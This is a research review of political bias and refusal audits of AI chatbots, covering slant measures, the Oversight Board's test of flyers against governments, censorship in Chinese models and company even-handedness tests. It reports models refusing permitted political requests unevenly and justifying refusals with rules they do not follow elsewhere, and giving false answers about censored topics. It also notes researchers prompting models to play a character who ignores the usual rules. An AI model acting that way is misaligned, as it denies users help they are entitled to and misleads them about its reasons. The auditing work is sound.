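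Röttger and colleagues compared the models' stances with those of self-identified Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. On 17 of the 20 issues that matched, the models were closer to the Democrats. Each group's score on an issue is the share in favour minus the share against, so +1 means unanimous support and −1 unanimous opposition. The models' scores were on average about 0.3 from Democrats' and 0.8 from Republicans'. But the models also differed from Democrats. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models opposed it at about −0.5. On ten of the issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party.

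The distances are rough because the 20 issues are the ones that happened to appear in both collections, and the website's voters are volunteers. The similarity between models is a firmer finding. Eight models from four developers had nearly the same defaults on almost every issue, and the clearest exceptions concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 mostly wrote positively about China's political system, while the others wrote more negatively.

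### A second axis

All of these studies place a model somewhere between the American left and right. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second axis, sociopolitical engagement, which measures how models respond to public issues on which the parties are supposedly less divided. For most topics it used survey questions with listed answers, so the study is closer to the questionnaire tests than to the free-text ones.

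The first axis covers abortion, immigration, the presidential election and which party handles particular issues better. In a 2024 version of the paper, Peng, Yang and colleagues explain the scoring. They asked each question ten times and sorted the replies into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. The basic score is the number of pro-Democrat replies minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total. They then reduced the score for inconsistency:

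weighted score = basic score × (1 − H / log₂ 3), where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the share of replies in one of the three categories, and the entropy H measures how spread out the replies are across them. A model whose ten replies are all pro-Democrat scores +1. A model with eight pro-Democrat and two neutral replies has a basic score of 0.8 but a weighted score of 0.44.

The 41 models averaged +0.23, with scores from −0.39 to +1. The researchers classed 10 models as left-leaning, 19 as centre-left, 12 as centre-right and none as strongly right-leaning. A strongly right-leaning model had to score below −0.4, and the lowest scorer, Google's Gemma 2 27B, was 0.01 above that threshold. The average is therefore better evidence of a leftward tendency than the absence of strongly right-leaning models.

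The second axis is a profile of five scores. Three measure how much concern or support a model expresses on climate change, discrimination and intervention abroad. The fourth measures its accuracy on political misinformation, and the fifth counts how many problems it names when asked for the most important national ones. The researchers grouped 34 models by their profiles. Models in one group, for example, expressed little concern about global issues, and those in another expressed very high concern about discrimination. The second group included both centre-left and centre-right models, so partisan direction did not fully predict which issues a model treated as serious.

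The second axis is probably no less partisan than the first. American parties disagree sharply over climate change and discrimination, and many Republicans will see a model that expresses strong concern about both as left-wing. The axis also combines attitudes with factual accuracy. The two should be measured separately when the dispute is over whether what looks like slant is just accuracy.

Many answers were also missing. When a model didn't give a valid answer, the researchers asked again, telling it to play a character who ignores the usual rules. The average response rate was still only 66%, and 45% for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The results therefore describe open models better than the closed ones most people use.

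### Evidence or slant

One defence of the models is that they report the evidence, and that the evidence sometimes favours the left's position. The LessWrong post gives the example of tariffs, arguing that ample evidence shows they tend to do harm and that most Republicans proudly cited this evidence before Trump. A model that gives only arguments against tariffs would count as left-leaning in the Post's test today, although its answer would have pleased many conservatives in 2010.

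Whether this defence works depends on the question. Data can support or undermine an answer to an empirical question, such as whether tariffs raise prices for domestic buyers. An assistant with good evidence should give the answer, with its uncertainties, whichever party dislikes it. Presenting the two sides as equally well supported when they aren't would be an error.

Whether the United States should abolish the death penalty is mainly a question of values. Two people can agree on how often courts convict the innocent and whether executions deter murder, and still disagree about whether some murderers deserve to die. The Alibaba model's answer about the value of life was slanted even if it contained no false statements, because it applied one side's values and left out the other's, which can't be justified as reporting evidence.

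Most policy questions have both a factual part and a value part. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked whether the US *should* enact more tariffs. A good answer could state as fact what tariffs do to prices, but it would also need to give the case for paying higher prices, perhaps to keep a steel industry the country would need in a war. Neither their study nor the Post's scored the two parts separately, so neither can show exactly how much of the lean comes from reporting evidence.

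Accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the lean. Hall describes the questions in their study as having no clear right answer, and Democrats and independents saw the slant too. GPT-5.5 also took the left's side on how much a country should tax the wealthy, which evidence can't settle. Some of the lean may still be a by-product of training for accuracy. Röttger and colleagues treat this as one possible cause among several, citing research by Suyash Fulay and others that found models trained to be "truthful" tend to lean left. That is sensible, because a habit learned from truthfulness training could spread to questions that have no factual answer.

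Text can be accurate and still slanted, so a developer who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss the slant. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o summarise historical events with a liberal or a conservative slant, changing only the framing, tone and emphasis while keeping every fact correct.

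The opposite error is false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when they are not. In early 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to the individual. Hall calls this the weakness people fear in neutrality at all costs. In a milder example from the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory, saying that it could strengthen the US economy. The Post's method counts that answer as balanced, just as it would a two-sided answer on taxes, so a high share of two-sided answers isn't automatically a good result. Some people would still want the argument included, since a user may need to know why anyone supports conquest.

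The neutral instruction has the same weakness. More talk of complexity and careful consideration suits a question like the death penalty, but it would mislead readers about whether vaccines cause autism. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", partly because some facts and principles should outweigh readers' impressions of slant, and partly because a neutral stance can favour the status quo. Trump's order calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality but doesn't specify which should prevail when a true answer looks partisan. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* treats neutrality as something developers can only approximate, and compares eight techniques for doing so. Developers can at least use the distinction between empirical and value questions to choose between truth-seeking and neutrality, though people will also dispute which questions have settled answers.

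### When partisans read the same text

Readers are imperfect judges of slant because their own politics affects what they notice. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Because of it, readers can sincerely complain of bias even when a text is even-handed.

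The effect probably explains part of the gap between the parties in the study by Westwood and colleagues, since Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same answers. It can't explain why Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party in the rerun from late summer 2025. If the answers had been neutral and each party had seen hostility to its own side, Democrats would have complained of a right-wing slant. Hiding the models' names also stopped readers from reacting to a company's reputation.

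The same ratings suggest that most people don't want an assistant that agrees with them. Each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did, but Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher. This result may be partly circular, because people who dislike an answer are more likely to call it slanted. The test of the neutral instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the text itself.

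Outside an experiment, users know which assistant they are talking to, and what they have heard about it can affect whether it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Participants who first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party changed their minds less than those who first read a neutral message. Calling an assistant "woke" can therefore make users less willing to accept its corrections, even accurate ones.

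*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) applies the idea of hostile media to national rivalry. It compares corrections of climate misinformation in China from a foreign AI with corrections from a domestic one. This kind of design separates the effect of the source's reputation from the effect of the wording, which ratings of anonymous answers can't do.

Wording still makes a difference to partisans. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that when language models edited news articles, people became more receptive to news from the other side. But the models' estimates of how much their edits had helped were too high, so developers who want to know whether an answer will seem fair to both parties need to ask people from both.

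## Which political requests assistants refuse, and whose

Refusals had little effect on the tests of written answers, because those tests mostly asked for views on policy or for ordinary essays and posts. Assistants refuse far more often when a user asks for material to use against a government, or asks about a subject that a government censors. Audits measure how often assistants refuse such requests, and some also measure whose requests fare worse.

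### Flyers and poems against governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what Meta removes from its platforms, published an audit of ten models from six developers, including one from Meta. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places where the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a ruling institution and the government in general. In March 2026 they put seven requests about each target to each of ten models, five times each. Of these 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable reply and the rest failed for technical reasons.

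Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for a justification of violence against the target and a limerick about that violence.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
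|---|---|---|
| Flyers and poems | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and poems was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

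The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so no Saudi or Thai law applied to the person asking. They also switched off the optional content filters of the cloud services they used, which means the models had probably learned to refuse these requests. The Board is mainly concerned that models may be extending one country's restrictions to users in another.

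The averages conceal large differences between models in their refusals of flyers and poems:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was restrictive but even, refusing about a quarter of the requests wherever the target was. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a single company policy probably doesn't explain the results.

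Local law does not fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the researchers requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, although Turkey is one of the restrictive places. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text. Sensitive subjects would include the status of Taiwan as well as laws against insulting a king.

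The flyer request also limits what the Board can conclude about users abroad, because it placed the protest in the country concerned. Someone who hands out a flyer against the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh could be in danger, so some caution was reasonable even though the request came from Australia. The Board argues that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane about events in China might get less help, but it did not test a request about a protest in Brisbane. The limericks are a cleaner test because they mention no protest, and most models refused them less often than the flyers.

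### Rules that seem not to exist

Models often justified a refusal by citing a general rule that they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Erdogan, citing in one reply a ban that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, with one reply claiming that it does not criticise specific world leaders, but it wrote all five against Trump.

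Other refusals cited real laws. Gemini 3 Pro's replies about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia almost all mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. As with Grok's account of its own training, neither kind of explanation establishes why the model refused. A user who believes the explanation doesn't get the flyer and may also be misled about the reason.

The Board does not know the cause. It suggests that models may have picked up the weaker differences from their training data and that the more consistent behaviour probably comes from post-training, but it could not test this because it examined only the replies. It therefore recommends that companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output and tell users when a legal restriction has influenced a reply.

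Separating political censorship from caution about harm is difficult even in principle. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) define censorship as refusing a request because its subject is politically sensitive. To test for it, they leave out the possibly harmful request and ask only whether the model can answer questions about a list of topics. They count a refusal as censorship. This is a sensible way to isolate the subject, but it can miss cases, since a model could agree to discuss Tibet and then decline the next question about it.

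### Equal refusals, unequal answers

Models often refused the Board's opinion requests, but no more often for one group of places than for the other. The high refusal rate depends largely on the Board's definition, which counted a reply as a refusal if it gave roughly equal reasons for yes and no and did not choose. When asked whether the user should support the Japanese government, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the decision depended on the user's own values. That reply did not follow the instruction to answer yes or no, but many people would consider it the right one.

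Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant to give opinions, whereas Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused. But Gemini 3 Flash had written every flyer and poem, and it was the most willing to justify violence against the authorities. It did so 46% of the time, sometimes by appealing to a right of revolution. Neither "censored" nor "unfiltered" accurately describes such a model for every kind of request.

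When models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments, which seems to favour free countries. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, which seems to favour the opposite. Of the 232 replies against protesting in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Many of the replies about restrictive places therefore seem to have been warning the user rather than defending the government, which partly explains the inconsistency.

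DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to explain as warnings. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a favourable opinion of Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 84% of 56. For Turkey, which also punishes critics, R1's figure was 2%. Counting only refusals would have revealed almost nothing notable about DeepSeek on these questions.

### Models from China

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five American ones:

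| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

China has required AI companies since August 2023 to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering AI services to the public. But the refusals could also come from the training data. Chinese text has been censored for decades, so a model trained on more of it might know less. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

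The difference between the two groups shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. If the Chinese models had refused more because they were technically weaker or built for customers with different tastes, they should have refused ordinary questions more often too. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the 2023 rules, also refused least. These results are consistent with regulation as an important cause, but the comparison is observational, and one early model is little evidence of what happened before the rules.

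Models also withheld information by giving wrong answers. Pan and Xu counted replies that missed every key part of the correct answer, and about 22% of DeepSeek's did. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The American models were completely wrong in 6% to 10% of cases, so some of these failures are ordinary errors. If DeepSeek's wrong answers are added to its refusals, it withheld or missed the answer about half the time or more.

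These refusals protect a government from criticism, and neither American party gains from them.

### What 700,000 replies can and can't measure

The largest audit, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, covers many more subjects. It collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, and accessed the online models through connections in up to 12 countries. On average, the models "moderated" 17.1% of replies on politics, compared with 52.8% on hate speech and 42.5% on sexuality.

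The 17.1% figure combines "hard" moderation, meaning outright refusals, with "soft" moderation, which includes evasive replies, heavy disclaimers, false statements and disagreement with the user, so it is not a refusal rate. For example, when the researchers sent Gemini the statement that gay people are a burden to society, it objected and argued that everyone deserves respect. They counted this as soft moderation because Gemini did not go along with the user's view, although it had answered the point directly and had not declined any request.

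The rate also depends heavily on which program labels the replies. Lipphardt and colleagues' own classifier labelled 53.9% of replies as soft moderation, while Google's Gemini labelled 15.7% of the same replies that way and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 16.7%. For WizardLM, a model without the usual safety training, GPT-4.1 mini gave the higher figure, labelling 42.1% of replies as moderated, compared with 13.2% for the custom classifier. The researchers checked over 12,000 labels by hand and judged their classifier accurate in 91% of cases. That supports it as a measure of soft moderation as they define it, but someone who considers disagreement a normal way to answer would get a much lower figure.

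Comparisons within the study are more informative than its overall rate because they use the same definition of moderation throughout. On statements about China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 47.2% of replies, while the other online models moderated 20.4%. This agrees with Pan and Xu's result, although the study used different prompts and a broader measure. Location also seemed to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over half of its replies to statements about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany, and about 29% when it came from Brazil. But the researchers did not repeat each query, so they could not measure how much a model's replies to the same statement vary by chance.

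### Developer access and web chat

Most audits send requests through the interface that companies sell to software developers, because a program can submit thousands of them. Ordinary users type into a web page or an app, where the company may add a system prompt or more filters. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements, 20 of them political, by both routes to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT running GPT-5. Two human raters and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated.

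| Rater | Gemini: web more / developer access more | ChatGPT: web more / developer access more |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6% / 4% | 3% / 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% / 9% | 18% / 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% / 6% | 78% / 5% |

These figures are shares of pairs, so the 18% is not ChatGPT's refusal rate on the web. All the raters found the web version more restrictive on balance, but they disagreed greatly on how much. The human raters, two of the paper's authors, found a difference of two statements in a hundred for each assistant. The study collected only one reply to each statement by each route. Two replies by the same route would sometimes differ too, and because the study did not measure how often, a difference of two statements could easily be chance.

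Reply length doesn't show a consistent pattern either. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the web as through developer access, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter. Web and developer access clearly produce different replies, but this study is too small to establish that web users face many more political refusals. The Oversight Board's results are also limited, because it tested models through developer access and did not try to reproduce what people see in a chat app.

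### The early tests of left and right

None of these audits compares requests from the American left with matching ones from the right. The first famous comparison was the pair of poem requests in early 2023, when ChatGPT declined to praise Trump and then praised Biden. The requests matched well, but there was only one pair. If ChatGPT had refused 30% of flattering poems about any politician at random, the chance of it refusing Trump's and writing Biden's would have been 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and the chance of the reverse would have been the same. A single pair can therefore look one-sided even when the assistant has no preference, and people are more likely to share lopsided results.

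The same caution applies to later trials of this kind. Requesting a protest chant for stricter immigration enforcement and one against it is a fair comparison because only the side changes, but making each request once is not enough to estimate a refusal gap.

In 2023, Rozado tested OpenAI's moderation tool for developers more systematically, by giving it the same derogatory statements about different groups. The tool flagged the statements as hateful more often when they were about liberals than when they were about conservatives. Because the statements were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the tool treated the two groups unequally. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, whose refusals are separate from the tool's flags.

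In the free-speech researchers' 2024 test, chatbots refused only one post of a pair 13 times, and each time it was the right-leaning one. If either side were equally likely to be refused, the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 1 in 4,000. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the pairs came from only nine questions and several chatbots may have learned the same behavior. Chance is still a poor explanation for the refusals in early 2024, though the test does not show that later chatbots behave the same way.

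### Refusing some users more than others

A newer way to look for one-sided refusal is to keep the question the same and change who asks it. *Framing the Narrative* did this for its survey questions with 2,700 user profiles, which combined a political ideology with race, gender, age and education. The researchers recorded how often each model refused on the first try, and three models refused conservatives clearly more often than liberals:

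| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative profiles 1.6 times as often as liberal ones, a gap of 13.4 percentage points. The newer Llama 4 Scout had a higher ratio, 4.4, but a smaller gap, 10.4 points. A ratio can be large simply because the lower rate is close to zero, so a report should give both rates.

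Llama 3.1 8B refused users with neutral profiles almost as often as conservatives, but answered liberals more readily. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, which suggests that any stated ideology made it more cautious, and a conservative one most. Both models answered conservatives less often than liberals, but a developer would have to correct the two patterns differently.

The gap in the two Llama models appeared on every topic, so subject matter does not explain it. On Gaza, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives 64.9% of the time and liberals 50.1%. The same model's refusal rate varied more by race than by ideology. It refused users described as Indigenous 43% of the time and users of every other race between 25% and 31%.

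Most of the other models had little or no gap. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the questions, and its refusal rates differed by no more than five points between ideologies. The other open models with enough data, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6 27B, refused less than 1%. One-sided refusal is a fault of particular models, and these results don't support a general claim that AI assistants refuse conservatives.

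The result is also limited to survey questions that asked the model to choose a position on a five-point scale, so a refusal meant that the user did not get the model's opinion. None of the requests was for a piece of writing, such as a conservative speech. When the models did answer, they tended to move towards the user's stated ideology. Conservatives who were refused may therefore have missed an answer they agreed with more often than a useful one.

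In Timoneda's scripted conversations, Claude showed the reverse pattern on abortion, taking a position far more often for strongly conservative users than for anyone else. Timoneda's users pressed Claude over a whole conversation, while *Framing the Narrative* supplied a biography and a single question. A company's models can evidently be less forthcoming with conservatives in one set-up and more forthcoming in another, so neither result supports a general conclusion about Claude.

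### Refusing one country's case and accepting the other's

Paired prompts can distinguish an assistant that refuses often from one that refuses unevenly. A recent example compares countries rather than parties. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios about war crimes and other breaches of international law, then swapped the names of the two countries and kept every other fact the same. In one version, Russia bombs an apartment building and kills Ukrainian civilians, and in the other, Ukraine does the same to Russian civilians. They asked seven open models to classify the act, rate its severity, or argue the case of the attacker or the victim.

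Each model received 600 pairs about countries in conflict or political tension. The last column below follows from the other two. If a share *r* of a model's replies are refusals, and it refuses only one side in a share *s* of pairs, then it refuses both sides in a share *r* − *s*/2 of pairs.

| Model | Replies refused | Pairs with only one refusal | Pairs with two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 13.2% |
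| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 1.3% | about 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused almost the same share of requests, but GPT-OSS-120B usually refused both versions of a scenario, while Qwen3.5-122B refused only one version in nearly a fifth of the pairs. The refusal rates in the first column don't show this difference. These figures count only full refusals, so in some of the uneven pairs the model may have partially refused the other version.

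Qwen3.5-122B also rejected the premise of only one version in 22.3% of pairs, for instance by responding that the events had not happened. Abboud and colleagues suggest that this could happen without favouritism, because a model with information about how two countries actually relate may treat one version as plausible and the other as absurd, and correct only the absurd one. When the researchers told the models to accept the stated facts, one-sided rejections fell and Qwen's treatment of the two countries became more even. Even if a correction doesn't reflect favouritism, a law student who asks for a country's defence in the less plausible version still doesn't get it.

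The results do not show whether these models would treat Republicans and Democrats unequally, but they illustrate why a test comparing left and right should report both rates, as some developers now do in their own tests.

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a refusal. An outright "I can't help with that" counts in every audit, but other replies do not:

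| Reply | Oversight Board | *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* | Pan and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long overview that never answers the question | Refusal | Soft moderation | Not a refusal |
| A false answer | Usually an answer | Soft moderation | Counted separately as inaccurate |

Pan and Xu identified refusals by typical phrases in replies within a length limit, so their count misses long evasions, though these may be recorded as inaccurate answers. The Board wrote separate criteria for each request. For example, if an assistant is asked for a flyer criticizing a president and writes a flattering one, the Board counts that as a refusal. It labelled 1,090 replies by hand to develop its classifiers, which then matched human judgments on 97% of a new sample. That accuracy makes its count reliable, but others may still define refusal differently.

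Whether a political gap appears can depend on whether evasions are counted along with explicit refusals. In *Framing the Narrative*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite explicitly refused only 5.4% of questions, with no gap above five points between liberal and conservative users. But even after repeated attempts, it gave no usable rating for 47% of conservative profiles and 37% of liberal ones, mostly because it wrote only an overview of the issue.

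The choice of topics matters just as much, because it can change which model looks stricter. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions on abortion but 4.5% of those on Gaza, while Llama 3.1 8B refused most often on Gaza, at 59%. The task matters too, since the same model may write a poem about a president but decline to write a flyer or give an opinion. Audits also differ in language, in whether they use developer access or web chat, and in how many times they ask each question.

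### How much refusals reveal about slant

A refusal gap is direct evidence of unequal service. If an assistant writes leaflets for one party but not the other, the second party's supporters are worse off, however fair the finished leaflets are. On American politics, the best evidence of such a gap comes from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 and the three recent models that refused conservative profiles more often. The right fared worse in all of these cases. But most of the recent models in the profile test had little or no gap in explicit refusals, and refusals were rare in the large writing tests.

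A low refusal rate is much weaker evidence about slant. The models in *IssueBench* rarely refused neutrally worded requests, but their essays were mostly closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. In the Board's opinion requests, refusal rates were equal across countries but the answers were unequal.

Refusals can also make up part of what looks like slant. Abboud and colleagues scored each pair of replies from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.96 across all pairs and 3.56 across those it answered without refusing. A good part of the unequal treatment was therefore refusal, though the answered pairs may also have been the easier ones. The rest was in the wording and reasoning of its answers. For comparison, the model scored 2.85 on pairs of fictional countries and countries with no recent conflict, where politics should make little difference.

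An assistant that treats matching requests from both parties alike can still affect the parties unequally. Suppose it refuses every request for campaign material on immigration but fulfills every such request on healthcare. A party campaigning mainly on immigration loses more than one campaigning mainly on healthcare. Paired prompts can't detect this because they compare the two sides within a topic. Detecting it would require a record of what each party's supporters actually ask for, but these audits used prompts that the researchers wrote or selected.

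## Company tests that score slant and refusals separately

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias within five weeks of each other in late 2025, and both report refusals separately from other kinds of slant. Politics may have influenced the timing. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". A month later the White House budget office told federal agencies they could ask suppliers for this kind of evidence, so a company that wants government customers has a commercial reason to do well on its own test. But Anthropic's test also fills a gap in the outside audits, because it compares more than a thousand requests from the American left with matching ones from the right.

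### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic had been testing its models with paired prompts since February 2025, largely by hand. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version. The researchers divided 60 broad subjects, such as police reform and abortion, into 150 topics, each with two opposing positions. They combined every topic with nine types of task to make 1,350 pairs of requests. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay about it, citing research that backs it up and telling a funny story that supports it.

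A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scores the replies in three ways. For even-handedness, it compares the two replies in a pair and rates them as similarly helpful or one as more helpful. The criteria are evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, originality for stories, and accuracy and clarity for explanations. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* states that a pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other should fail.

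The grader rates each reply for refusal on a five-step scale, from doing what the user asked to declining without offering anything else. The last two steps count as refusals. The fourth covers replies that offer something useful but don't do the task, so a balanced overview in place of a persuasive essay can count as a refusal. Caveats and warnings don't count as refusals if the model does the task.

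The third score, opposing perspectives, measures how often replies include substantial counterarguments or doubts. A high score isn't always good. A student preparing for a debate may want the other side's arguments, but a campaign volunteer who asked for a leaflet probably doesn't.

The first results, from November 2025, covered six models:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Opposing perspectives |
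|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 9% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | near 0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 9% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% | 31% |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. It ran the Claude models with the system prompt from its public website, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. This difference could therefore explain part of the five- or six-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude, though Gemini came first without a system prompt.

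### Pairs refused on both sides

A pair passes the even-handedness test if the model refuses both sides. Amayuelas and colleagues, whose grading instructions follow Anthropic's, told the grader that it is "fine if it declines the task for both groups", and assigned two refusals the same verdict as two helpful replies. A model that refused everything would therefore score 100% for even-handedness with a 100% refusal rate, so the two figures need to appear together.

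This rule affects real scores. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported these results for two recent models without a system prompt:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% | 2.1% |

Mythos 5 failed about 69 of the 1,350 pairs. But 5.1% of its 2,700 replies is about 138 refusals. Even if every failed pair contained one refusal, another 69 refusals must have fallen in pairs that passed, and a pair containing a refusal should pass only if the model declined both requests. On that reasoning, Mythos 5 refused both sides of at least 34 pairs or so. (The calculation assumes that Anthropic counts refusals reply by reply and that its grader failed every pair with a single refusal.)

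Mythos 5.1 failed only about 23 pairs. Anthropic attributes the improvement to fairer treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals also fell, so the model did not become more even-handed simply by declining more often.

Ordinary users get the same model under the name Fable 5.1, with stricter limits on biology and hacking and the website's system prompt. In that setup, it was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models and more likely than any of them to mention opposing views. Scores on the test were already high in April 2026, when Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Differences of a point or two between reports mean little, because the company sometimes updates the evaluation and a model's replies vary between runs.

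### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its researchers chose 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and wrote five questions on each: a neutral one, a mildly worded one from each side, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the border, for instance, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one of an invasion. The researchers also wrote model answers to show what they considered objective. A grader model, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, then scores each reply for five kinds of bias:

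| Axis | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and intensifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer |
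| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's Model Spec |

The grader also gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models, and says the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. The rubric is strict enough that even the researchers' own reference answers did not score zero. When bias appeared, it was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. Unjustified refusals were rare.

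The overall score has no direction, so 0.107 doesn't show whether GPT-4o's replies favoured the left or the right. The only directional result OpenAI gives is that charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may have echoed angry liberals more readily than angry conservatives, which would be a leftward slant, but OpenAI doesn't break the result down enough to establish this.

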